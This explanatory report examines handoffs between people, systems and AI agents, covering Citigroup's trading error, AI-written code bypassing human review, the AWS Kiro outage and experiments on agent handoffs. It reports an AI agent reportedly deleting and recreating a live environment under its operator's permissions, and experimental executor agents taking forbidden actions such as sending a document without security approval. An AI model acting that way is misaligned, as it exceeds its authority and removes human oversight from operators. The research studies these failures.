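The order system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader could override all at once without scrolling down. One soft block should have shown that the whole basket exceeded $100 million. Because of the missing price, it showed only that the system could not find the total, and it was at the bottom of the list.

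| Control | Who could let the order through | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks | No trader | Stopped $248 billion |
| Soft blocks | The trader who placed the order | The trader overrode them |
| Final confirmation | The trader who placed the order | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Suspensions during trading | The monitoring desk | Halted orders worth $163 billion |
| Alerts about large orders | The orders continued unless someone intervened | Nobody intervened |

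The controls that worked did not depend on the trader noticing the mistake. Hard blocks cancelled orders outright, and suspended orders stayed suspended until someone released them. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the excessive size remained a binding condition. The soft blocks and alerts gave the same information but did not stop the order.

A better-designed pop-up would have helped, but probably not enough. The final confirmation was much shorter and showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader still clicked "OK", possibly out of habit. After an earlier error, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that pop-ups about prices and limits appeared frequently. Citigroup's auditors had also found that nobody monitored whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks.

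Two further hard blocks could have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion, but the London desk had no such limit. London did block orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume when they went directly to an exchange, but not when they went through the algorithm. As at Angrois, the protection existed elsewhere but did not cover the place where the error occurred.

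Hard blocks also have weaknesses. If the trader had typed an extra zero in the correct field, the order would have been for $580 million. The New York limit would not have blocked it, and the trader would have seen only a warning. Firms can't set every limit just above the size of a normal order without blocking legitimate large trades, so warnings are still useful for orders that are unusual but possible.

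A limit also works only if the people it restrains cannot change it. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed a maximum value in another system about 985 times without the required approval, raising it in 31 cases. Staff can bypass approvals in cloud operations too.

When a hard limit stops an order, someone must decide what to do next, which creates a new handoff. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no limit on the price. The desk did not know enough about the order to handle the rejection safely, because the trader had not told it about the matching sale and the monitoring software did not link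 the two orders. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### A monitoring desk that had just changed hands

Citigroup had staff assigned to notice orders like the one on 2 May. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order went through, the desk that monitored the firm's own algorithmic trades handed its duties to another desk because of planned leave. The second desk normally monitored trades for outside clients. It received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, on a screen that showed they all came from one trader, but did not pass them on. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called trading desks within the firm and searched news services for the cause.

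A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first team's replacement at 09:31, about twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. At 09:07 the risk system showed a large and growing negative position where the trader expected a positive one. This check succeeded because it showed the desk's current position, whereas the earlier check had relied on a price that was missing.

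The handover at 08:48 had moved responsibility to a desk whose staff were present and had the right screen. But they did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of the firm's own orders, and they were busy with clients when the suspensions occurred. The FCA also found that the original monitoring desk was understaffed and had been carrying a vacancy for a year.

### Where each mistake entered the system

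At Knight, a person made a mistake while installing software, and the automated system repeated its effects days later. Knight had several checks on customers' orders before they reached the router, but these could not reveal the fault because the orders were valid. It needed a check on the router's output that compared the orders leaving with those that had entered.

At Citigroup, the order already contained the mistake when the trader submitted it, so a check on the basket's total value could have caught it before any automated trading began. The later systems split the basket into smaller orders, which made the error harder to recognise from any one of them.

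Both kinds of failure can also occur at the same firm. In January 2021, Citigroup's trading business asked its engineers to switch off checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also disabled a control against duplicate orders. That May, a year before the London error, the firm sent more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped them. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who had received no alert because the control that would have triggered it was off.

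The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following trades from one system to the next. Tests of the whole path could have shown that the London basket had no overall limit. An equivalent test at Knight would have sent a flagged order through each of the eight servers.

### Rules on pre-trade controls and kill switches

**Pre-trade controls** are checks that a firm applies before an order reaches the market. A **kill switch** cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. Regulators already required pre-trade controls before both incidents, so neither case shows what happens without that requirement.

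The American rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits. Brokers must review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance review found that the firm met the rule, but the review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

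The main law in Europe is MiFID II, whose requirements Britain also applies. According to the FCA's summary, firms must have controls on price, value and volume, monitor trading in real time, test their systems before use and have a kill switch. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, a total of about £61.6 million after each gave a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

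Citigroup tightened its limits within two weeks of the error. It added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London and lowered the limit on each share order from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower order limit alone would not have been enough, because the 291 orders that passed the hard blocks could still have totaled almost $73 billion if each had been just under $250 million. The firm also restored the 5% threshold for a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. It had raised the threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

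ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator, published guidance in February for national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* explains that the guidance draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, conducted after a flash crash in Nordic stock markets in 2022. The guidance requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It also requires limits on how often an algorithm can repeat a trade automatically, which would address a failure like Knight's. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that firms should check cumulative totals, so that splitting a large order does not get it past a limit.

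A kill switch is useful only once someone realises that trading has gone wrong. At Citigroup, the trader discovered the problem about ten minutes after the first sales. Cancelling the order then took three and a half minutes and several attempts. A kill switch also can't reverse completed trades, so a firm still needs limits that act before anyone notices a problem.

### AI agents in trading

Human traders think AI agents are a long way from replacing them, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in this conclusion, but a regulator's account of current use partly supports it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change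 quickly (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

Greg Ruppert is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, he writes that brokers are beginning to explore AI agents that devise trading strategies and carry out trades, and that existing rules still apply when firms use them. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to record its actions and how to restrict what it can do. These suggestions do not create new legal requirements.

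Existing hard limits can apply to an agent's orders as they do to a person's, provided the agent cannot change the limits or send orders by another route. Soft warnings are harder to adapt. If the agent that placed an order can also dismiss the warning, the firm has recreated the arrangement that failed at Citigroup. If every warning goes to a person instead, there could be more than anyone can review properly. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

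Guidance from the European regulator ESMA also says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, according to Linklaters. EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026) reports that the Swiss financial regulator FINMA wants firms to strengthen governance, restrict what autonomous AI systems can access and monitor how they operate.

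Even if every firm stayed within its own limits, the market could fall sharply if many agents reacted to the same news by selling. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank told Parliament in April that it was studying this kind of herding, and rejected lawmakers' criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden says the Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of agents make them herd. She also raises the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

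## Software engineering: when AI writes code faster than people can review it

No single number can show whether a change to a program is safe, so software teams usually ask a colleague to read the change before it takes effect. AI tools now produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. Researchers followed one company for more than two years and found that people ended up reading a smaller share of the changes, while AI checked most of them.

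### From pull request to deployment

Developers keep a program's code in a shared **repository**. To change it, a developer edits a separate copy and saves the edits in small, reversible bundles called **commits**. The developer then opens a **pull request**, a proposal to add those commits to the main version. In **code review**, one or more colleagues read the proposal, comment on particular lines, and approve it, reject it or ask for revisions. **Merging** adds an approved change to the main version, and **deployment** puts that version into service.

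An AI agent can do everything up to opening the pull request. The work then goes to the developer who assigned the task, and then to a reviewer acting for the team. Developers often skip the first check. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-checking software, so it has an interest in the result. If the developer hasn't read the code, the reviewer is the first person to do so.

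Review is the main handoff from AI to people because the team has to repair, extend and answer for the code after merging it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) explains that review finds defects and also spreads knowledge and shared ownership of the code. The chaining model counts only the time that checking takes, but checking is also how a software team learns code it may later have to fix.

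A pull request shows every changed line but may not show the reasons for the changes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed what developers write about review in blogs and on Reddit. Developers commonly complain that reviewers have to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code because no human author can explain it. The same problem arises when one coding agent resumes another's unfinished work.

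### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, paid for AI coding tools and set no limits on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

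He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already much more productive. They then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. For example, if a developer's output rose by 30% while the comparison group's rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be about 18% (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18). The method assumes that adopters' output would have followed the same trend as the comparison group's if they had not started using AI. Before adoption, adopters' output had not been rising relative to that of non-users, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

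Output per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use to about 46%. Much of the remaining increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once, so the study can't show how much of it was due to AI. The size of AI's effect is also uncertain, because two statistical methods designed for people who adopt at different times put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure was significant at the 5% level. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

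The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The table gives the shares that He and colleagues report, and uses the growth in volume to estimate what happened to the numbers:

| Review | Share of pull requests | Number, for every 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39% → 21% | 39 → 65 |
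| A person approved without comment | About half throughout | 50 → 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11% → 32% | 11 → 99 |
| AI reviewed, with or without a person | 19% → 84% | 19 → 260 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so they were still reviewing carefully. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and spent the extra effort approving others without comment.

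Human review did not get faster either. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging or closing, even after He and colleagues controlled for the author, the month and the size of the change. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically. The company kept up with the volume mainly by letting changes bypass human reviewers.

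Public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, show a different trend. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged pull requests written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, similar to the share for people's code. In 40% of cases, however, the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had given it the task. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author.

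### What stable revert rates show about quality

If less human review had let through many more faulty changes, developers would probably have undone more of them. He and colleagues found that **reverts**, pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests across the company than before, and that the share did not rise when a developer adopted AI. The number of reverts per developer increased by 1.4 times, but the number of all pull requests increased by 1.8 times. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

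He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, but developers revert a change only when someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and chooses to revert rather than repair. Counting reverts therefore misses faults that developers fix with new code, undiscovered security holes, and working code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

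The study's careful comparison also covers only output, not review. AI review spread across the whole company at about the same time, so no group of developers remained under the old system as a comparison. AI reviewers may therefore have caught what people would have caught. The missing human reviews may also have caught little, since people were already approving half of all pull requests without comment.

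### More code than finished software

A company can merge more pull requests without giving its customers much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

The researchers studied three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three:

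| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

According to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the figure for releases reflects only the first two kinds of tool, because agents that work alone can't publish releases. With those two kinds alone, commits rose 2.4 times, so the gap remains wide.

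Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that it is hard. As an illustration, suppose that finished output *Y* depends equally on code *C* and human effort *H*, and that all three start at 1:

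*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, finished output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%.

Review can explain only part of the gap, because the steepest fall in the table is between lines of code and commits, before a colleague has reviewed anything. Developers may also be putting more changes into each release, which a count of releases would miss. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. They found that more new apps appeared in three of four large app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not yet found them.

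### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported two months later that an AI agent had caused it. Amazon published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon set out its own in a blog post and in statements to reporters:

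| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption | A brief interruption to one service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro had its operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the changes | A misconfigured role gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
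| The part AI played | Engineers let the agent act without intervening, which made the outage "entirely foreseeable" | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
| A second incident | Another AI tool had also caused an outage at AWS | It happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS |

TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon first called the claim that the second incident affected AWS "entirely false", and only afterwards told GeekWire where that incident had taken place.

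The two explanations of the December incident are compatible, because both involve permissions. A cloud system usually decides whether to carry out a command by checking what the account or role that sent it may do. It does not check whether a person or an agent chose the command. The effect on approval depends on whose permissions the agent has:

| Arrangement | Who decides to delete | Who else must agree |
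|---|---|---|
| An engineer, under the usual rule | The engineer | A second engineer |
| An agent with its own, limited permissions | The agent proposes it | An engineer who has permission to delete |
| An agent with its operator's full permissions | The agent | Nobody, unless the agent asks its operator |

In the last case, the agent no longer needs to hand the work to someone with more authority, because the system already treats it as that person. The Financial Times's sources said AWS would normally have required a second person's approval but did not in this case.

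Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure which actions it may take. The request goes to the operator who set the task, much as Citigroup's warnings went to the trader, who could dismiss them. Amazon does not say in its statement whether Kiro asked for permission to make the changes in December.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand, but that engineer would at least have decided to delete something. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a problem may learn of the deletion afterwards. Permissions that are tolerable for a careful person can therefore be too broad for an agent acting in that person's name.

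AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is reasonably consistent with Amazon's claim that the cause was user error, since a second reviewer can also catch a person's mistake. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, similarly told TechTarget that nobody should have had that much access without peer review, with or without AI. The Decoder, however, sees some tension between the new requirement and Amazon's claim.

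### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their account information. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives details of two incidents:

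- **2 March:** customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was part of the cause.
- **5 March:** Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

Amazon says that only one of the week's incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If both accounts are correct, this was probably the 2 March incident, although that connection appears in neither. Amazon attributes the incident to its systems, which let one team's error spread too far, and regards that cause as unrelated to AI.

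According to Roytburg's summary of the Financial Times's reporting, however, an early version of a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the phrase was wrong or merely embarrassing.

The wiki incident was a failed handoff of knowledge. A person who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists. An AI answer based on that page can look as current as any other, so the engineer loses a clue that the information may be out of date. This is close to what Shi and colleagues call confidence laundering. Stricter review of AI-written code would not have prevented the incident, because a person made the change.

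News reports disagree about what Amazon did next. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon says this and other reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. NDTV describes a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated checks against the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

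Amazon's denial is consistent with the 90-day reset. As NDTV describes them, the extra reviews depended on which system an engineer was changing, not on whether AI had helped. Basing the rule on the system is also more sensible, because it would cover both a person acting on bad AI advice and a change like the one on 5 March.

### Should people still review all code?

Newman and colleagues describe two extreme positions in the debate over human code review. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and OpenAI has also developed software with little or no human involvement. At the other extreme, guidelines from the software security foundation OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, require a person to review every pull request.

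The best argument for dropping universal review is that a rule can require approval but can't make reviewers pay attention. At the company He and colleagues studied, for every 39 pull requests people commented on before the increase, they would have had to comment on about 121 afterward to keep the same share. They commented on about 65. Requiring them to approve the rest would probably have produced more approvals without comment, and a record suggesting that someone had checked the code. Developers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues say that reviewers get tired and skim, and that polished AI code makes them less wary. An AI reviewer can respond within minutes, and a team can quickly undo many kinds of faulty change. The revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied stayed stable, which is some evidence that a team can greatly reduce human review without immediate trouble.

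Supporters of human review can reply that reviewers have to find faults in the code and also decide whether the change solves the right problem. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers who answered the question said they now spent more effort on the second task, and 15% disagreed. An AI reviewer that relied on the same outdated wiki as an AI author could approve the author's mistake.

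People also need to understand the code well enough to take over when something breaks. Agarwal and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which shallow reviews leave developers with less skill and less knowledge of the code, which makes their later reviews worse. This resembles Bainbridge's argument about process operators. Agarwal and colleagues base their account on what developers have written about their work, and present it as a theory for others to test. Revert rates over a few months would be a poor way to detect this loss of skill and knowledge.

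The arithmetic is a serious objection to reviewing every change with equal care, but a company can still reserve human review for changes that could do serious or irreversible harm. Someone then has to identify those changes, and a mistake could let a dangerous one through without a human check. Amazon's list of 335 systems was one way to identify risky changes, though a change to a system outside the list might still disrupt one on it.

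Adding AI reviewers may not help developers keep up with the volume of code. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This doesn't prove that AI review is useless, because overloaded developers may be more likely to adopt it. Developers gave better ratings to organisational support and time for review, and to moving some of the work back to the code's authors. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors repeatedly run AI review and correct their code before they submit a pull request. The developer who gave the agent its task would then have to deal with the obvious problems before asking a colleague to read the code.

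## AI agents: what is lost when one takes over from another

An AI agent that takes over another agent's unfinished task has only the files and whatever record the first agent left. Four groups of researchers tested such handoffs in 2026. One studied whether binding conditions survive the handoff, and the other three measured how well the second agent continues the work.

### A missing approval that no longer stops anything

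Sun and colleagues tested how often AI agents lose binding conditions, such as the missing return scan in the refund example, when they pass work on. Each trial had three stages:

1. **Reviewer:** a model with access to all the rules and permissions identifies the condition that blocks the task.
2. **Handoff:** a model turns the review into a summary, plan or note for the next agent.
3. **Executor:** a model reads the handoff and the goal, then chooses from a fixed list of actions. It cannot look up the full rules or find out whether anyone has given approval.

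In one task, an agent has to send out a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline. The company requires a security review before anyone shares such a document externally, and nobody has approved this one. The four fields of the condition changed as follows:

| Field | Reviewer's finding | Handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send | Approval "should not block the deadline" |
| Unresolved prerequisite | Approval from the security review | A formality to complete afterwards |
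| Responsible authority | The security reviewers | Nobody in particular |
| Admissible fallback | Request approval | None. The instruction is to send the summary |

The executor acknowledged that approval was still missing but asked to send the summary anyway. As in the refund example, the agent taking over knew about the condition but did not treat it as binding, so a test that checked only whether the handoff mentioned every important fact could have missed the problem.

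The main experiment had 1,296 trials with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in every trial, so any loss happened later. Sun and colleagues counted a condition as weakened if the handoff left out an essential part of it, deferred it or reduced it to a remark. Separately, they counted how often the executor chose a forbidden action.

| What happened to the condition in the handoff | Weakened | Forbidden action |
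|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly (the controls) | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Described repeatedly as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set beside a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised in a format meant to preserve it | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarising damaged more handoffs than leaving the condition to the next agent, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions. One possible reason is that a deferred condition can look like permission. In one example, an old memory note appeared to authorise the action, and the duty to check it passed to the next agent with nobody named as responsible. Summaries could also create false permission. One omitted that an approval was not transferable, so the approval of one ticket seemed to cover a copy of it.

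These percentages do not estimate how often agents in real companies ignore missing approvals. All the tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The researchers deliberately put pressure on the handoffs, for example by placing a deadline ahead of the condition. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere remarks, which made a weakened condition more likely to lead to a forbidden action. In the trials with repeated summarising, a single model response simulated every stage.

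The comparison with the controls is more reliable, because the tasks, permissions and models were the same and only the handoff differed. But across all conditions, including the controls, the share of forbidden actions ranged from zero for one model configuration to 58.3% for another.

### Repairing the record or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per test. In some tests they repaired the handoff, and in others they changed the executor's instructions instead.

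| Change | Executor recognised the condition | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status restored | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Executor told to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Executor given a strict authorisation rule | 85.9% | 0% |

The stop status mattered most. In a related test with newly written handoffs, the executor chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time when nothing was repaired. Adding only the stop status reduced this to zero, while adding only the unresolved prerequisite left it at 73.4%. Mentioning a missing approval rarely stopped the executor unless the handoff also made clear that the work could not go ahead without that approval.

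Restoring the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action, which could have made the executor's choice too easy. But the new recommendation can't account for the whole effect, because forbidden actions fell to zero even when the researchers restored everything except the fallback.

An authorisation check prevented nearly all forbidden actions by making the executor look for permission before acting. It didn't repair the handoff, which still described the approval as a formality, and the condition remained weakened in 95.3% of cases. The check won't help another agent that later uses the same handoff to write a plan, or an auditor who reads it to find out what happened. A company that looked only at the final action would wrongly conclude that its handoffs worked.

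The check has an advantage, though, because it can work when nobody knows the handoff is damaged. The researchers restored the fields by copying the correct information from the original task, so their result shows how well an executor behaves with a complete record, but not how an agent could discover that its record is incomplete.

### What a coding agent has to rediscover

A poor record can also waste work, even when it doesn't lead to a forbidden action. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the extra effort a coding agent needs when its predecessor leaves too little information. They used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public software projects, with automated tests that check whether an agent has solved each one.

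An agent based on Qwen, a freely downloadable model, started 75 of these tasks. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the program, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if it got that far. This gave 181 handoff points. At each one they froze the code and gave it to a new agent with one of four records:

- **Code only:** the files as the first agent left them.
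- **Full log:** everything the first agent had done and seen.
- **Summary:** a free-form account.
- **Structured notes:** fixed fields for matters such as the changed files, the latest test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next step.

Three models acted as receivers, for a total of 2,172 runs. The researchers measured effort by counting events, meaning each action by the model and each result from a tool. The ranges in the table cover the three receivers:

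| Record | Median events | Share of tasks solved | Typical length of first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 49 to 175 | 34.3% to 46.4% | 7,200 characters |
| Full log | 57% to 59% fewer | 6.1 to 14.9 points higher | 87,000 characters |
| Summary | 30% to 46% fewer | 1.7 to 9.4 points higher | 9,800 characters |
| Structured notes | 20% to 44% fewer | 1.1 to 10.5 points higher | 10,000 characters |

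The full log made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but it at least halved the total text the receiver processed, because the receiver needed fewer steps afterwards. These figures exclude the work of writing the summaries and notes.

The saving in effort was more consistent than the gain in solved tasks. It appeared with every receiver, and again when the researchers repeated some takeovers and tried other models as the first agent. The full log helped all three receivers solve more tasks, but the shorter records produced a statistically significant gain for only one of them, Devstral.

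A record was especially useful at the 31 handoff points that followed a failed test. The files show how the code has changed, but not which test failed or why the first agent responded as it did. At these points, Devstral solved 19.4% of the tasks with the code alone and 38.7% with the full log.

Part of the benefit came from telling the receiver that there was nothing left to fix. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the code was already correct and the receiver only had to avoid breaking it. Devstral kept 47 of these solutions intact with the code alone and 60 with a summary, which accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with summaries. On unfinished tasks, even the best record for each receiver raised the share solved to only between 23.6% and 28.2%.

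When KC and Budathoki read individual runs, they found that short records sometimes left out an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Receivers could also accept a wrong interpretation and continue with an approach that wasn't working. In one case, the structured notes left the test status unclear and the receiver using them failed, while receivers with the summary or the full log succeeded. In another, only the receiver with the structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the first agent's partial fix.

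### Switching between cheaper and stronger models

The two agents in a handoff may also differ in ability. A developer might start a task with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one if the first does poorly, or use a strong model for the hard part and a cheaper one to finish. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of switch on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

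Across 58,000 runs, the study used two pairs of models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger Sol. It switched models at seven different points. The receiving model always got the edited files, and with them either the full record, a summary written by one of the two models, or no record.

The results for switching from the cheaper model to the stronger one were as follows:

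| Arrangement | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Switch with the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Switch with the cheaper model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Switch with no record | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
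| Discard the work and restart with the stronger model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

With the full record, the stronger model made up less than half of the difference in quality between the two models. For Claude, this was also the most expensive arrangement in the table. Throwing away the cheaper model's work and starting again with the stronger model would have solved more tasks for a little over half the price. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from separate runs of each model, so the success rate for restarting is by definition that of the stronger model alone.

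Giving the stronger Claude model the full record cost more than giving it the cheaper model's summary, mostly because each step after the handoff cost 2.2 times as much. The number of steps was similar.

The lower quality is harder to explain. The stronger model may have followed the weaker one's mistaken ideas. The edited files probably did some harm as well, since the stronger model solved fewer tasks when it inherited only those files than when it started afresh. The comparison between records is also flawed, because only receivers with a summary or no record were told that another agent had worked on the task. That notice may have caused some of the improvement.

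Switching from the stronger model to the cheaper one had the opposite pattern:

| Arrangement | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |
| Switch with the full record | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| Switch with the stronger model's summary | 66.8% | $0.52 | 79.8% | $0.43 |
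| Switch with no record | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |

The figures for each model alone differ between the tables because each comparison includes only the tasks still unfinished at the switch. Here the record helped the receiver. Without it, the cheaper Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps after the handoff as with the stronger model's summary, and the cheaper GPT model took twice as many. Both models had the stronger model's edits but apparently had to work out the reasoning behind them.

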